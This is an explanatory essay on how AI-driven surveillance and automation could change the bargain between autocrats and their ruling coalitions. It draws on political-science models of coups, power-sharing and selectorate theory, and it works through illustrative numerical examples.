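# How advanced AI could change the bargain between autocrats and their ruling coalitions

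## Why does an autocrat need allies?

An autocracy is a state whose people have no regular opportunity to replace the government by voting. Autocracies include absolute monarchies, military juntas, one-party states and states ruled by a single strongman. "Dictatorship" and "authoritarian regime" mean much the same thing. An autocrat usually holds far more power than an elected head of government, but not enough to govern without help. Autocrats need soldiers and police to carry out orders, officials to run ministries, and money to pay them all. No dictator rules alone, as Egorov and Sonin (2026) put it in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, and even the strongest must consider how each decision will affect their chances of survival.

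A dictator cannot rule without the support of certain people, whom political scientists call the ruling coalition. Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) defines the coalition as the supporters whose power, added to the dictator's own, is enough to keep the regime alive. They are typically senior officers, security chiefs, party leaders, major officials and business owners, who could also help to remove the leader. Svolik's opening example is Bashar al-Asad, who trained as an eye doctor and was living in London when his elder brother, the intended heir to the Syrian presidency, died in a car accident in 1994. Their father, Hafez al-Asad, spent his last years removing potential challengers and assembling old comrades-in-arms, businessmen and officials of the ruling Baath Party who would back the new heir. Bashar inherited these allies when he became president in July 2000,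 and he could not have governed without them.

In return for their support, allies want offices, income or a say in decisions. Most autocracies rest on this bargain, and researchers have begun to ask how it would change if artificial intelligence (AI) could watch the allies or do their work.

### The two problems of authoritarian rule

Svolik argues that two conflicts shape the politics of every dictatorship. The first is between the rulers and the majority excluded from power, and he calls containing that majority the problem of authoritarian control. The second is between the dictator and his allies, which he calls the problem of authoritarian power-sharing. Aristotle noticed the same two dangers in oligarchies, whose members could come into conflict with the people and with one another.

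The second conflict is especially dangerous in a dictatorship because no independent authority exists to enforce agreements among the powerful, and violence is always available as a last resort. If a leader promises a general that he will keep his command, no court will hold the leader to it, so the general has little reason to rely on the promise unless he can retaliate if it is broken. *Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell, 2023) reserves the term power-sharing for deals that have this kind of backing. A minister's salary, car and house are merely spoils if the ruler can take them back without consequences.

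Svolik identified 316 authoritarian leaders who held office for at least a day between 1946 and 2008 and lost it by non-constitutional means. He could clearly establish how 303 of them fell, and he used the record to test popular accounts of falling dictators, which tend to feature a crowd in the capital's main square.

| How the leader lost office | Leaders | Share of 303 |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
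| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Resignation under public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Insiders here are people from the leader's inner circle, the government or the repressive apparatus. Svolik calls any removal by insiders a coup d'état, whether or not soldiers took part, which is broader than everyday usage. Leaders in their first months might be unusually easy to topple, but coups remain the most common form of exit when Svolik excludes those who lasted less than a year.

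The figure is a share of forced exits, so it leaves out dictators who died naturally, lost an election or passed the throne to an heir. The categories also overlap, since insiders may act because a crowd has frightened them, and a crowd may win because soldiers stood aside. The count stops in 2008. According to a summary on the blog Democracy Digest, the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright regard mass protest as the most significant threat to the typical authoritarian regime today. Their claim is about regimes, while Svolik counted leaders. Both can be true because a coup often replaces the leader but leaves the regime in place. Judging by the historical record, a leader who wants to stay in power still has most reason to worry about colleagues.

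### What the allies do

The work that makes allies necessary falls roughly into five jobs: coercion, administration, information, revenue and legitimacy.

Coercion comes first because a ruler who loses it can fall within days. Romania in 1989 is the standard case. After nearly a decade of severe shortages, riots broke out in the town of Timișoara, and the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn them. The crowd of about 100,000 turned on him. He promised higher salaries, and when that failed he ordered the security forces to clear the square. Protests spread across the country, and the army then refused to go on using force. Within three days Ceaușescu was under arrest, and a firing squad shot him and his wife after a summary military trial. Svolik rightly classes this as a defeat by the masses, but the soldiers' refusal decided it. Better surveillance might not have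 helped. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian 2026) argues that seeing dissent is different from suppressing it, and that the henchmen who do the suppressing can shirk, defect or disobey. They can also turn their weapons on the ruler they protect, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma.

Administrators seldom stop work so dramatically. They delay, leak, lose the file or quietly decline to cooperate. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (2026), the political scientist Maria Nagawa explains that they can do this because politicians cannot perfectly observe what officials want or do. Nagawa focuses mainly on civil servants as a safeguard of democracy, but she also draws on cases from authoritarian regimes, where the mechanism is the same. If officials choose not to carry out an order, the ruler may not find out for months.

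An autocrat also needs allies for information. A ruler has to know which province is restless, which governor is stealing and which general is talking to whom. Free newspapers might report some of this, but they could also help opponents organize, so the ruler relies on subordinates. Subordinates have their own reasons to shade the truth, and the most able are also the most dangerous, which is why autocrats often appoint weaker, safer people (the loyalty-competence trade-off). Egorov and Sonin observe that dictators end up, almost as a rule, in an informational vacuum, surrounded by people who are loyal and incompetent. If the reports stop altogether, the ruler cannot tell whether a rumored revolt is real. When the mercenary commander Yevgeny Prigozhin sent an armed column toward Moscow in June 2023, Vladimir Putin depended on his security services to tell him what was going on, as the political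 scientist Seva Gunitsky notes in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026).

Revenue comes through business owners, managers of state companies and tax officials, who withdraw their support slowly and mostly invisibly. Owners who expect the state to seize their firms stop investing, or move what they can abroad. Egorov and Sonin describe how taking over businesses where no law protects property weakens everyone's incentive to produce, while whatever the ruler hands to loyalists is no longer there to pay for police and secret services. A fall in revenue also strains the other jobs that allies do, since soldiers and officials expect their wages. Any single businessman probably has little power over the ruler, who can usually find a replacement, but owners as a group matter more.

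The last job, lending legitimacy, is the hardest to measure. Legitimacy means that people generally accept the ruler's right to rule, or at least that nobody important disputes it. Allies supply it by appearing on the platform, voting the right way and staging elections whose implausible results project strength. Defections undermine this display, as when Marina Ovsyannikova, who worked for Russian state television, ran onto a news broadcast with an anti-war sign soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The government survived this without much trouble, so a lone defector poses little danger herself, but other insiders may conclude that many of their colleagues feel the same way. Plotters also want legitimacy, which may be why the faction of the Baath Party that brought Hafez al-Asad to power in 1970 named its takeover the Corrective Revolution.

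### Two kinds of leverage, and rulers who escape one of them

Allies have two kinds of leverage over a ruler. Leverage by withdrawal comes from doing work the ruler needs and being able to stop, as the Romanian army did in 1989. Leverage by removal comes from being able to overthrow the ruler. Leonid Brezhnev and his colleagues used it in October 1964 to oust the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

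An autocrat's allies can threaten to withdraw their cooperation or to remove the leader from power. Withdrawal works only if the ally is hard to replace. A tax collector can resign with little effect if a hundred others are trained to do the job. Removal takes weapons or high office, and enough trust among the plotters to act together before the leader finds out. A general who commands troops near the capital can make both threats, while an engineer who keeps the power stations running may have considerable leverage by threatening to quit but almost no means of removing the leader.

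Some leaders get free of their coalitions. Personalist rule is autocracy in which one leader controls appointments, policy and the security forces, and neither the party nor the army can constrain that leader. Joseph Stalin began as first among equals in the Soviet leadership, but after the purges of the 1930s he could decide the fate of every Soviet official. Svolik separates "contested" autocrats, whose allies can still threaten a rebellion, from "established" ones, whose allies no longer can. In his account, a leader becomes established through a series of power grabs. The allies are never certain that a rebellion would succeed, so they may let one grab pass, and each success makes the next harder to resist. He expects this outcome to be rare but to recur in every type of dictatorship. Usually, though, leaders remain constrained. Egorov and Sonin cite research which found that many non-democracies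 are balances among factions, none of which can defeat the rest.

Personalist rulers tend to last. Fidel Castro governed Cuba for about half a century. When such leaders do lose power, the cause usually lies outside the inner circle, as it did with Saddam Hussein (a foreign invasion), Muammar Qaddafi (an uprising) and Stalin (a stroke). Yet even Stalin needed ministers, generals and policemen to do the work, though he had broken their ability to remove him and could have any one of them shot. So far, personalist rulers have escaped their allies' power to remove them but only partly escaped their power to withdraw cooperation.

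### What AI adds

By late 2026 AI systems can read and summarize documents in bulk, transcribe and translate speech, recognize faces in camera footage, and write software, reports and propaganda. AI agents are systems that can also pursue a goal through long programming or office tasks with little supervision, planning the steps, operating other software and checking the results. They still make mistakes, and the methods for ensuring that they do what their owners intend are imperfect. An autocrat could use AI systems to watch subordinates more closely or to replace them, which Gunitsky calls monitoring and substitution. Much of the work of administration and information is reading, writing and sorting, which these systems do best, but arresting a rival still takes people.

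Control of an AI system depends on its weights, computing power and updates. Weights are the billions of numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds. They are stored in a computer file, so anyone with a copy and suitable machines can run the model without asking its maker. Computing power means the specialized chips, housed in data centers, on which developers train models and users run them. According to The Insider, an investigative news outlet, China is the only non-democratic state with everything it needs to build an AI surveillance system by itself. Others must buy or rent at least part of one. Updates are the changes that engineers make after a system is in service, by retraining it on new data or altering its instructions or software. An update can correct a fault, but it can also change whom the system flags as a threat or whose orders it follows.

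A regime that rents an AI model doesn't hold its weights or the chips it runs on, and can lose access overnight. Gunitsky reports that in June 2026 a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from accessing the two most advanced models from Anthropic, an American developer. The company switched them off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on June 30.

Researchers draw opposite conclusions from this. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, argues that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that this reliance spreads power through society. It predicts that sufficiently advanced AI, loyal to a single person, would remove this constraint. A leader could then replace the state's whole workforce, including the closest allies, and strikes or refusals would no longer be effective. The report assumes AI systems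 that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning, along with robots that can replace soldiers, and it acknowledges that AI would not be loyal to leaders by default. If those conditions were met, the likely result would be personalist rule more complete than Stalin's.

Gunitsky, summarizing an article he wrote with the security expert Bruce Schneier, predicts that a dictator who automates the old subordinates would come to rely on a smaller and less transparent group. AI systems need engineers to build, maintain and retrain them, and the work is too technical for a ruler to judge. He and Schneier call this group digital praetorians, after the Roman guard that protected emperors and sometimes killed them. A broader term is operators, meaning the engineers, firms and officials who build, run, update and secure the systems on which a regime relies.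 Gunitsky limits his claim to the foreseeable future, and mentions a prominent AI researcher who told him that the systems would soon be fully autonomous. Much of the disagreement is about whether that researcher is right and, if not, whether a ruler could tell when the operators were cheating.

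## What makes a bargain between an autocrat and allies hold?

How far AI could upset the bargain between a ruler and his allies depends on what holds it together now. A ruler who faces a revolt in the provinces might promise a general the governorship of a rich region for putting it down. Once the general wins, the ruler needs him less and is tempted to give the governorship, which is still valuable, to a cousin. No court enforces a ruler's promises, so a general who foresees this will fight half-heartedly or stay in barracks. The ruler therefore also suffers from being unable to bind himself. Economists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would gain from a deal, but one of them will later benefit from breaking it and cannot convince the other that he won't.

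In their survey of game-theoretic work, *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) find the problem of unenforceable promises throughout authoritarian politics. A regime encourages business owners to invest and then confiscates the returns. It promises soldiers money and privileges for crushing a protest, then withdraws them once the protest is over. Someone plotting to replace the ruler has the same problem, since he can offer his recruits only promises.

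The allies have to enforce the deal themselves, by threatening to remove the ruler or to stop working for him. Theorists have written mostly about the threat of removal, and they have found that, surprisingly, it can benefit the ruler.

### Why a ruler might want allies who can remove him

In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, the economist Roger Myerson (2008) argued that a ruler should prefer allies strong enough to hurt him. He imagines an island whose ruler collects a steady income. Now and then a challenger appears, and the ruler must beat him in battle or lose everything. The ruler's odds improve with the number of captains who fight for him, each of whom brings men and bears a cost for doing so. The captains will fight only if their pay in the quiet years after a victory makes up for the cost and the risk. But the ruler can govern without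 them in those years, so he is tempted to stop paying.

Whether the bargain holds depends on how the other captains react when the ruler cheats one of them. An absolute ruler, in Myerson's sense, deals with each captain separately, so only the victim finds out. He can stop paying a few captains without alarming the rest. Every captain knows this and doubts that enough others will turn up for the next battle. A ruler with a court gathers the captains regularly, so they learn of any mistreatment, and even one courtier's unexplained absence can be enough to alert them. Captains in a weak court can punish the ruler only by staying home when the next challenger comes, while those in a strong court can depose him at once.

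Myerson works this out for an island that yields 90 a year, where a challenger arrives every five years on average and a battle costs each captain 5. An absolute ruler cannot credibly recruit anyone if his rivals command more than about 12 captains. The limit is about 16 with a weak court and about 38 with a strong one. When every contender can build a strong court, each ends up with 30 captains. Each captain then receives 2.5 a year, so the ruler pays out 75 of his 90.

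A weak court fails here because the ruler does better to stop paying everyone and live on the full 90 until the next challenger arrives. By Myerson's formulas, that is worth 360 to him, against less than 110 for keeping a paid force of any size. Only the threat of immediate removal deters him, not the prospect of fighting the next battle alone. A ruler whom nobody can remove therefore cannot raise 30 captains, and he loses to a rival who can.

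Ivan the Terrible and Stalin, who terrorized their own courtiers, seem to contradict this. Myerson treats them as exceptions whose early supporters misjudged them, and he regards the secure privileges of the Soviet elite after Stalin's death as closer to the normal pattern. That explanation seems a little convenient, though he is surely right that Stalin could not have recruited followers in 1917 by announcing the purges.

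Advanced AI could undermine Myerson's assumption that a ruler needs willing help in a crisis. In his argument, every regime eventually faces a serious challenge, and winning a chaotic battle takes captains with a stake in the outcome. He also notes that a ruler who could always recruit new supporters freely would have no reason to pay the old ones for past service. AI systems able to stand in for captains would be such recruits, and a ruler with enough of them would no longer need a reputation for keeping promises.

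### How much one missing ally matters

Gehlbach and colleagues reduce the argument to a ruler and two allies. The ruler faces a challenge in each of two periods. He survives for certain if both allies exert themselves, may survive if only one does, and falls if neither does. He pays wages between the two challenges, after he has benefited from the allies' first effort.

Suppose, for illustration, that each effort costs an ally 6 and that he gains 8 if the ruler survives both challenges. Two efforts cost 12, so the ruler must add a wage of 4 to make the ally's service worthwhile. If survival is worth 10 to the ruler, he keeps 2 after paying both allies.

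The ruler could also pay one ally and cheat the other. If the allies cannot share information, the cheated one stops fighting for him, while the paid one continues, unaware of the cheating. The ruler saves 4 but has to rely on one ally, so whether he cheats depends on how well he could manage with only that ally's support. If the allies meet in a legislature or party committee, both learn of the cheating and stop fighting for him, and he loses power.

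| Chance of surviving with one ally | If the allies cannot compare notes | If the allies can compare notes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | He pays both and keeps 2, since cheating one would leave him 1 on average | He pays both |
| 70% | He would cheat one, which leaves him 3 on average, so the allies do not trust him | He pays both, since cheating one would cost him everything |
| 80% | He would pay neither, so the allies do not trust him | He would pay neither, so the allies do not trust him |

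In the bottom row, the ruler is so strong that an ally would gain by fighting the second battle alone (an 80% chance of winning 8 is worth 6.4, more than the 6 lost in effort). The allies' threat to stop fighting is then not credible, and a committee cannot make it credible. When the ruler is weak, the threat is credible without a committee, because everyone can see that he needs every ally. Gehlbach and colleagues conclude that institutions help rulers of intermediate strength.

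AI that let one ministry cover for another would raise the figure in the left-hand column, and could make the ruler's promises less believable before anyone had lost a job. In the model this would hurt the ruler too, because he falls at the first challenge if neither ally helps. Gehlbach and colleagues assume that a ruler with no allies has no chance of surviving a challenge, and full automation would change that.

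### Power grabs that the allies cannot see clearly

Cheating in these models is either visible or hidden, but real allies usually see something and have to guess what it means. Svolik built his theory of dictatorship on this difficulty, first in the article *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009) and then in his 2012 book. The dictator works largely in secret to gain power at the coalition's expense, and the coalition tries to deter him by threatening a coup. He might move a friendly officer to the garrison near the capital or set up a small office that reports only to him, but either step could also be routine administration.

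The allies therefore have to decide how strong the signs of a power grab must be before they attempt a coup. If they act on weak signs, they will sometimes risk their lives to overthrow a leader who has not tried to take more power, but if they wait for proof, he may be too powerful to remove by then. Whatever they choose, the threat of a coup only partly deters him, because he can hope that a given power grab will look harmless.

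Luck helps decide whether a contested dictator becomes what Svolik calls established, so powerful that a revolt is no longer worth attempting, however clear the evidence against him. Of two leaders with the same ambitions and the same kind of coalition, one may fall in his third year because his allies mistake an innocent reshuffle for a power grab, while the other makes several real grabs that nobody notices in time and dies in office. This helps explain why dictators' time in power varies so much, and why some gather far more power than others.

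One remedy is to let the allies see more of what the leader does. Boix and Svolik (2009), in a working paper published as a journal article in 2013, argue that parties, ruling councils and legislatures serve this purpose. A politburo that meets every week gives its members a regular view of appointments and spending, and a formal rule such as a term limit makes an otherwise ambiguous step an obvious breach. The leader also benefits, since allies who can check on him are less likely to revolt by mistake. But such bodies work only if the allies could rebel when they discover the leader cheating.

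AI could therefore push a contested dictatorship towards an established one by improving the leader's odds in a fight or by making his moves harder to interpret, for example by hiding a purge of officers among thousands of plausible personnel decisions. In theory, the allies could use the same tools to search the records for a pattern, if the leader gave them access.

### Seats, guns and slow work

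The political scientist Anne Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain a leader only when they give other elites access to the state, because access strengthens potential challengers and limits the leader's discretion over power and resources. By this standard, giving an ally control of the defense ministry would constrain a leader far more than giving him a seat on a council that hears reports.

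Meng, Jack Paine and Robert Powell distinguish two ways to make a ruler worse off for breaking a promise. One is institutional enforcement, in which the ruler hands over control of some decisions or lets a court rule against him. But many autocrats can pack the legislature, dismiss the party's leaders or override a term limit with little consequence, and their promise to govern through institutions is then no more credible than any other promise. In 2019 Sudan's military pledged elections within 39 months, but it still ruled the country in 2022.

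Coercive enforcement relies on allies having weapons. A defense minister who is not one of the ruler's cronies influences military appointments and deployments, so a ruler who tries to sack him risks a coup. Former rebels who keep their arms after a civil war have similar protection. Coercive and institutional enforcement overlap in cases like Myerson's court, an institution that has force because of what the captains would do after meeting there.

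An ally who has the weapons to defend his share can also use them to seize the whole, which Meng and colleagues call a double-edged sword. Researchers disagree about which effect is stronger. Philip Roessler and Meng both assume that bringing rivals into government in postcolonial Africa made it easier for those rivals to stage a coup. Roessler expects conflict because he thinks rulers' promises remained unreliable even so, while Meng expects stability because Meng thinks a place in government let rivals protect their future income. Paine suggests that the outcome varied by country, with power-sharing deals often breaking down where large precolonial states had left a history of warfare and slave raiding, and usually holding elsewhere.

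Meng and colleagues argue that a calculating ruler shares power if his allies can punish him for refusing, if they won't move against him once he agrees, and if what he gains is worth what he gives up. The last condition can fail even when sharing power would keep him in office for life. Paine models a ruler who would rather take nearly everything now and probably be overthrown later.

Allies can also punish an autocrat peacefully. They can hide assets, decline to invest or leave the country, which Meng and colleagues call exit. Medieval European monarchs granted charters and parliamentary seats in return for taxes on trade because merchants could easily conceal their wealth. One researcher found that the rule of law in China is stronger in regions where foreign investors dominate, since foreign capital can leave more easily.

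Officials can punish a ruler by working slowly. Dragu and Polborn, in the *Journal of Politics*, model administrators who put little effort into illegal orders because they might face sanctions once the ruler has lost power. The ruler may then be better off with a lawful policy that officials carry out well than with the unlawful one he prefers, carried out badly. This restraint is fragile because each administrator's choice depends on what the others will do, so the same laws may restrain one ruler but not another. The prospect of a future trial would not deter an automated system.

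### A one-year example

The following example, with numbers invented for this text, separates leverage by removal from leverage by withdrawal. A ruler and his allies together produce a yearly pot of 100. The ruler proposes a split and hands over the allies' share immediately, so for this one year he has no promise to break. The allies can accept the offer or revolt. A revolt succeeds with probability *p* and wins them the whole 100. If it fails, it costs them 20. On average a revolt is worth

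100*p* − 20(1 − *p*),

and the allies will accept nothing less.

At *p* = 0.4 the formula gives 40 − 12 = 28, so the ruler hands over that much and keeps 72. At *p* = 0.2 it gives 20 − 16 = 4, and he keeps 96. At *p* = 1/6 it gives zero, and below that the allies would expect to lose by revolting, so he doesn't need to offer them anything. Their income has fallen from 28 to zero, although they do the same work and there has been no violence.

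Now suppose the ruler can also expel the allies, and the expulsion succeeds. He then keeps whatever the country yields without their work. If that is 60, he prefers to share and keep 72. If AI does most of the work and the country yields 90 without them, he prefers to expel them, even though their chance of winning a revolt is still 0.4.

The odds of a successful revolt determine the least the allies will accept, and the value of their work determines the most the ruler will pay. If a pot of 100 would shrink to 60 without them, he would pay up to 40 to keep them, but if it would shrink only to 90, he would pay no more than 10. The two sides can make a bargain as long as the allies' minimum is below the ruler's maximum.

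| Situation | Odds of a successful revolt | Least the allies accept | Most the ruler will pay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.4 | 28 | 40 | He shares and keeps 72 |
| AI exposes plots | 0.2 | 4 | 40 | He shares and keeps 96 |
| AI does most of the work | 0.4 | 28 | 10 | He expels the allies and keeps 90 |
| AI does both | 0.2 | 4 | 10 | He shares and keeps 96 |

AI can weaken one kind of leverage without the other, with quite different results. Better surveillance lowers what the ruler must pay allies, so there is little reason to remove those who still do useful work. Automation alone makes allies' work worth less relative to their pay while they remain dangerous, which gives the ruler the strongest motive for a purge. In the last row, the allies keep their offices but become close to ordinary employees. They might hold out for more than 4 if they had good jobs waiting elsewhere,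 which the example ignores.

The result in the third row depends heavily on the assumption that expulsion succeeds. Suppose the allies might hear of the plan and revolt first, with the usual 0.4 chance of success. If the ruler surprises them, he has 90. If he doesn't, he has a 0.6 chance of surviving, so his expected value is 54. He therefore needs a better than even chance of surprise before expulsion beats the 72 he could have by sharing. Even a ruler who has automated his ministries does better to keep sharing if he cannot keep the plan secret from his generals.

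### Divided allies and uncertain odds

The example treats the allies as one person. Suppose instead that there are two, and that a revolt has a 0.4 chance of succeeding if both join but only a 0.15 chance if one acts alone, which is too low to make a solo attempt worthwhile. Together they could claim 28, or 14 each. But the ruler can offer one of them 15 and the other nothing. The favored ally then does better than he would by rebelling, the other has no reason to rebel alone, and the ruler keeps 85. Gehlbach and colleagues describe a model of divide and rule in which the ruler does not even have to pay the 15. He threatens to take money from any group that opposes him and give it to groups that support him. Because the threat is credible against every group, he can keep the revenue for himself.

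Divisions can also bring down the strongest figure. Gehlbach and colleagues illustrate this with a model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, in which four members of a regime have power of 3, 4, 5 and 10, and any group can eliminate the rest if its combined power is greater. The three weaker members, who have 12 between them, eliminate the strongest because none of them would be safe with someone more powerful than any two of them. The three can then coexist, because if two eliminated the third, the stronger of the pair could eliminate the weaker. Acemoglu and colleagues compare the strongest member's fate with that of Lavrentiy Beria, the security chief whom the rest of the Soviet leadership eliminated after Stalin's death.

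If Stalin rejoins the group with power of 20, all five members survive. The other four have 22 between them, but the man with 10 will not join a plot against Stalin because he would be eliminated next. If AI raised the leader's power from 20 to 21, nothing would change. At 23, he could eliminate everyone else without help. Observers who watched only for visible changes in the regime might conclude that AI was making no difference until shortly before the leader eliminated the others.

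These games leave out most of what makes up a real regime. Egorov and Sonin warn that a game between a dictator and a subordinate resembles an actual dictatorship about as much as a game between a principal and an agent resembles a firm. We can use such models to understand why a promise is or is not believable, but not to find the value of *p* in Russia or Saudi Arabia.

A ruler and his allies may not know how likely a revolt is to succeed, and that can be enough to start a fight. Suppose new surveillance has convinced the ruler that a revolt's chance of success has dropped to 0.2, while the allies still put it at 0.4 because they are sure that a regiment he thinks is loyal to him would side with them. He offers them 4, they want 28, and they revolt. If they are right about the regiment, a split of 30 for them and 70 for him would have been better for both sides than the revolt. AI that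 is overconfident in its reports on the allies would make this mistake more likely.

Zhaotian Luo's *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics* (2023) shows that suspicion can cause conflict even when both sides know the current odds. In Luo's model, the ruler sometimes gets an opportunity to increase his chance of winning a fight, up to a physical limit that depends on factors such as geography, logistics and military technology. If that limit is moderate, the two sides can settle on a lower one, which the ruler respects because crossing it would start a conflict. They could settle on any of several limits, some much stricter than others. If they fail to settle on one, each expects the worst of the other and they fight. Communication helps them avoid this failure but makes it much harder for the ruler to commit to restraint, which complicates the view that councils and legislatures stabilize a bargain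 by getting people to talk.

AI for weapons or policing would probably raise the physical limit on how powerful a ruler can become. Luo finds that a higher limit can make a ruler easier to constrain, because it makes the opposition's threat to punish a power grab more credible. But when the limit is extremely high, no power-sharing agreement holds. A ruler who could become almost unbeatable cannot convincingly promise not to, and allies who expect this have a reason to fight while they still can.

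## What does selectorate theory predict if AI lets a leader rule with fewer supporters?

The games in the previous section start with a given set of allies. Selectorate theory is about how a leader's spending changes with the number of supporters he needs. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) and meant it to cover democracies as well as dictatorships.

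The selectorate (size S) consists of the people who have a real say in choosing the leader and could hope to join the leader's supporters. Depending on the country, they may qualify by birth, wealth, sex or special skills. The winning coalition (size W) is the subset whose support is enough for a leader to hold office. W is roughly the number of people in the ruling coalition.

Leaders in the theory want to stay in office and, once that is safe, to keep as much revenue as they can. They buy support with private goods, such as cash and lucrative jobs, which only the coalition receives, and with public goods, such as roads and civil liberties, which everyone enjoys. Suppose a clinic costs 10 and each supporter values it the same as 0.05 in cash. Pleasing 500 supporters equally with cash would cost 25, so the leader builds the clinic, which the whole district can use. Pleasing ten supporters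 with cash would cost only 0.5, so the leader pays them instead of building the clinic.

The size of the coalition also affects its loyalty. Supporters know that the current leader wants them around him, but they don't know whom a rival would want. The rival needs W people to take power, and afterwards he can choose a new coalition from the whole selectorate, S. Someone who helped him therefore has only a W/S chance of keeping a place. The lower that ratio, the more a supporter risks by defecting and the less the leader has to give him to keep him loyal.

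### The price of a supporter

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, express this as an equation covering both public and private goods. The equation becomes much simpler if the leader spends only on private goods and supporters care only about how much money they receive.

Let *R* be the yearly revenue and *z* the yearly payment to each supporter. The discount factor *d* is the weight a supporter gives to a payment next year compared with one today. A supporter who stays loyal gets *z* a year forever, which is worth *z*/(1 − *d*) today, or 5*z* if *d* = 0.8.

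A rival can offer, at most, the whole of the first year's revenue divided among the people he needs, which is *R*/*W* each. After that, a defector has a *W*/*S* chance of receiving *z* a year. An income that starts next year is worth *d*/(1 − *d*), or four times, the yearly amount. The leader survives if he pays just enough to match this offer:

*z*/(1 − *d*) = *R*/*W* + [*d*/(1 − *d*)] × (*W*/*S*) × *z*

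Solving for *z* gives

*z* = (*R*/*W*) × (1 − *d*)/(1 − *dW*/*S*).

In a simple example, a leader has revenue of 100 and a selectorate of 1,000 people. If he needs 500 supporters, a rival can offer each of them 0.2 now and a 50% chance of a place in the coalition later, so the leader has to pay each one about 0.07, or 33 in total. If he needs only ten, a rival can offer each of them 10 now but a 1% chance of a place later, so the leader has to pay each one about 2.0, or 20 in total. He keeps 80 instead of 67, and the ten remaining supporters each receive 30 times as much. The other 490 lose their income, and ordinary citizens lose public services such as clinics.

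Cutting supporters soon stops saving the leader much money. However few he needs, a rival can still offer them a whole year's revenue, so he must always spend at least *R*(1 − *d*), which is 20 in this example. Going from ten supporters to one would save him 0.14. A leader who already rules with a handful of people would therefore have almost no financial reason to replace them with machines, though he might still do it out of fear.

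These figures also depend on revenue staying at 100. If dismissing the 490 and closing the clinics pushed revenue below about 84, the leader would be worse off. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith assume that public goods make citizens more productive and so raise tax income, which limits how far most leaders want to cut those goods. Oil and foreign aid weaken that limit because they bring in money without much effort from citizens, and leaders who have them gain more from a small coalition. An economy largely run by AI systems might have the same effect.

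### Why supporters resist a smaller coalition

Any of the 500 who knew he would be among the final ten would welcome the change. Without that knowledge, a member has one chance in 50 of receiving 2.0, which is worth 0.04 on average, less than the 0.07 he already has. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also find in their fuller model that supporters oppose purges on average. A supporter who knew he was the leader's least favorite would defect as soon as he sensed a purge coming, so the leader has to conceal his preferences and reveal the purge only once it is done.

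Saddam Hussein purged part of his ruling coalition in July 1979, six days after taking over the Iraqi presidency. He gathered the leading figures of the government at the Baath Party headquarters and announced that he had discovered a plot, which was probably fictional. He read out the names of 68 alleged plotters one at a time, and armed guards took away those who would not leave. The regime later executed 22 of them. Once the remaining men realized they were safe, they cheered him vigorously. Saddam had the meeting filmed and distributed the video widely.

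Automation would be harder to introduce by surprise within a week. A ministry has to buy the systems, connect them to its records and test them against the officials whose work they copy, and those officials can probably guess that they will be replaced.

Trimming a broad coalition gradually is also dangerous for the leader, because in the formula it at first makes even the remaining supporters poorer. With a selectorate of 1,000, each supporter gets 0.079 in a coalition of 900 but only 0.064 in a coalition of 625, the size at which pay is lowest. *Coups* (2025), a journal article that extends selectorate theory, identifies a coalition close to this size as one of three conditions that make a coup likely. Yet the leaders with most reason to fear a coup may be the most eager to cut their coalitions. *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2023)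 argues that leaders become more autocratic when they fear insiders more than the masses.

### Three ways AI could change the numbers

People who say AI will let a leader rule with fewer supporters usually mean a smaller W. AI could also make each supporter easier to replace, which in this theory means a larger S for the same W. For example, if an AI system did the difficult part of a tax inspector's or staff officer's job, many more people could fill the post. AI could instead shrink S if only people with access to the main systems mattered in a power struggle, since provincial governors and retired generals would then drop out of the selectorate.

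Here is what each change does to a leader who starts with 500 supporters.

| Change | W | S | Each supporter gets | Total bill | Leader keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 1,000 | 0.07 | 33 | 67 |
| Fewer supporters needed | 10 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 20 | 80 |
| Supporters easier to replace | 500 | 10,000 | 0.04 | 21 | 79 |
| Smaller selectorate | 500 | 600 | 0.12 | 60 | 40 |
| Coalition and selectorate both shrink | 10 | 20 | 3.3 | 33 | 67 |

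Widening the pool of replacements helps the leader almost as much as cutting the coalition to ten. Every supporter keeps his post but loses more than a third of his pay. Shrinking the selectorate, by contrast, strengthens the supporters. They are harder to replace and know that any new leader would need most of them too, so they can demand 60 of the 100.

The last row may be the most realistic for a regime that relies heavily on AI. The leader needs only ten supporters, but just 20 people in the country could do what they do, perhaps because they are the engineers who run the systems. He spends no less than when he needed 500 supporters out of 1,000, and because the money is split among only ten people, each of them is rich.

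### When ten people are enough

The theory assumes that a rival needs as many supporters as the leader does. If a leader can hold power with ten people, a rival can take it with ten, at least one of whom must come from the leader's own circle. This assumption makes sense when a country's institutions set the number, as when a politburo requires a certain number of votes. AI could make the assumption false, because a leader who controls the AI systems might need fewer supporters than a rival who doesn't.

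The equation still works if the leader and the rival need different numbers of supporters, although this goes beyond the original theory. Suppose the leader rules with ten supporters because the AI systems obey him alone, while a rival would have to assemble 500 people without those systems and could rule with ten only after seizing them. The rival can then offer each recruit only 0.2. If instead any one of the leader's ten can hand over the systems, a rival needs only one defector and can offer that person the whole 100.

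| Leader needs | Rival needs | Each supporter gets | Total bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.0 | 20 |
| 10 | 500 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 1 | 20 | 200, twice the revenue |

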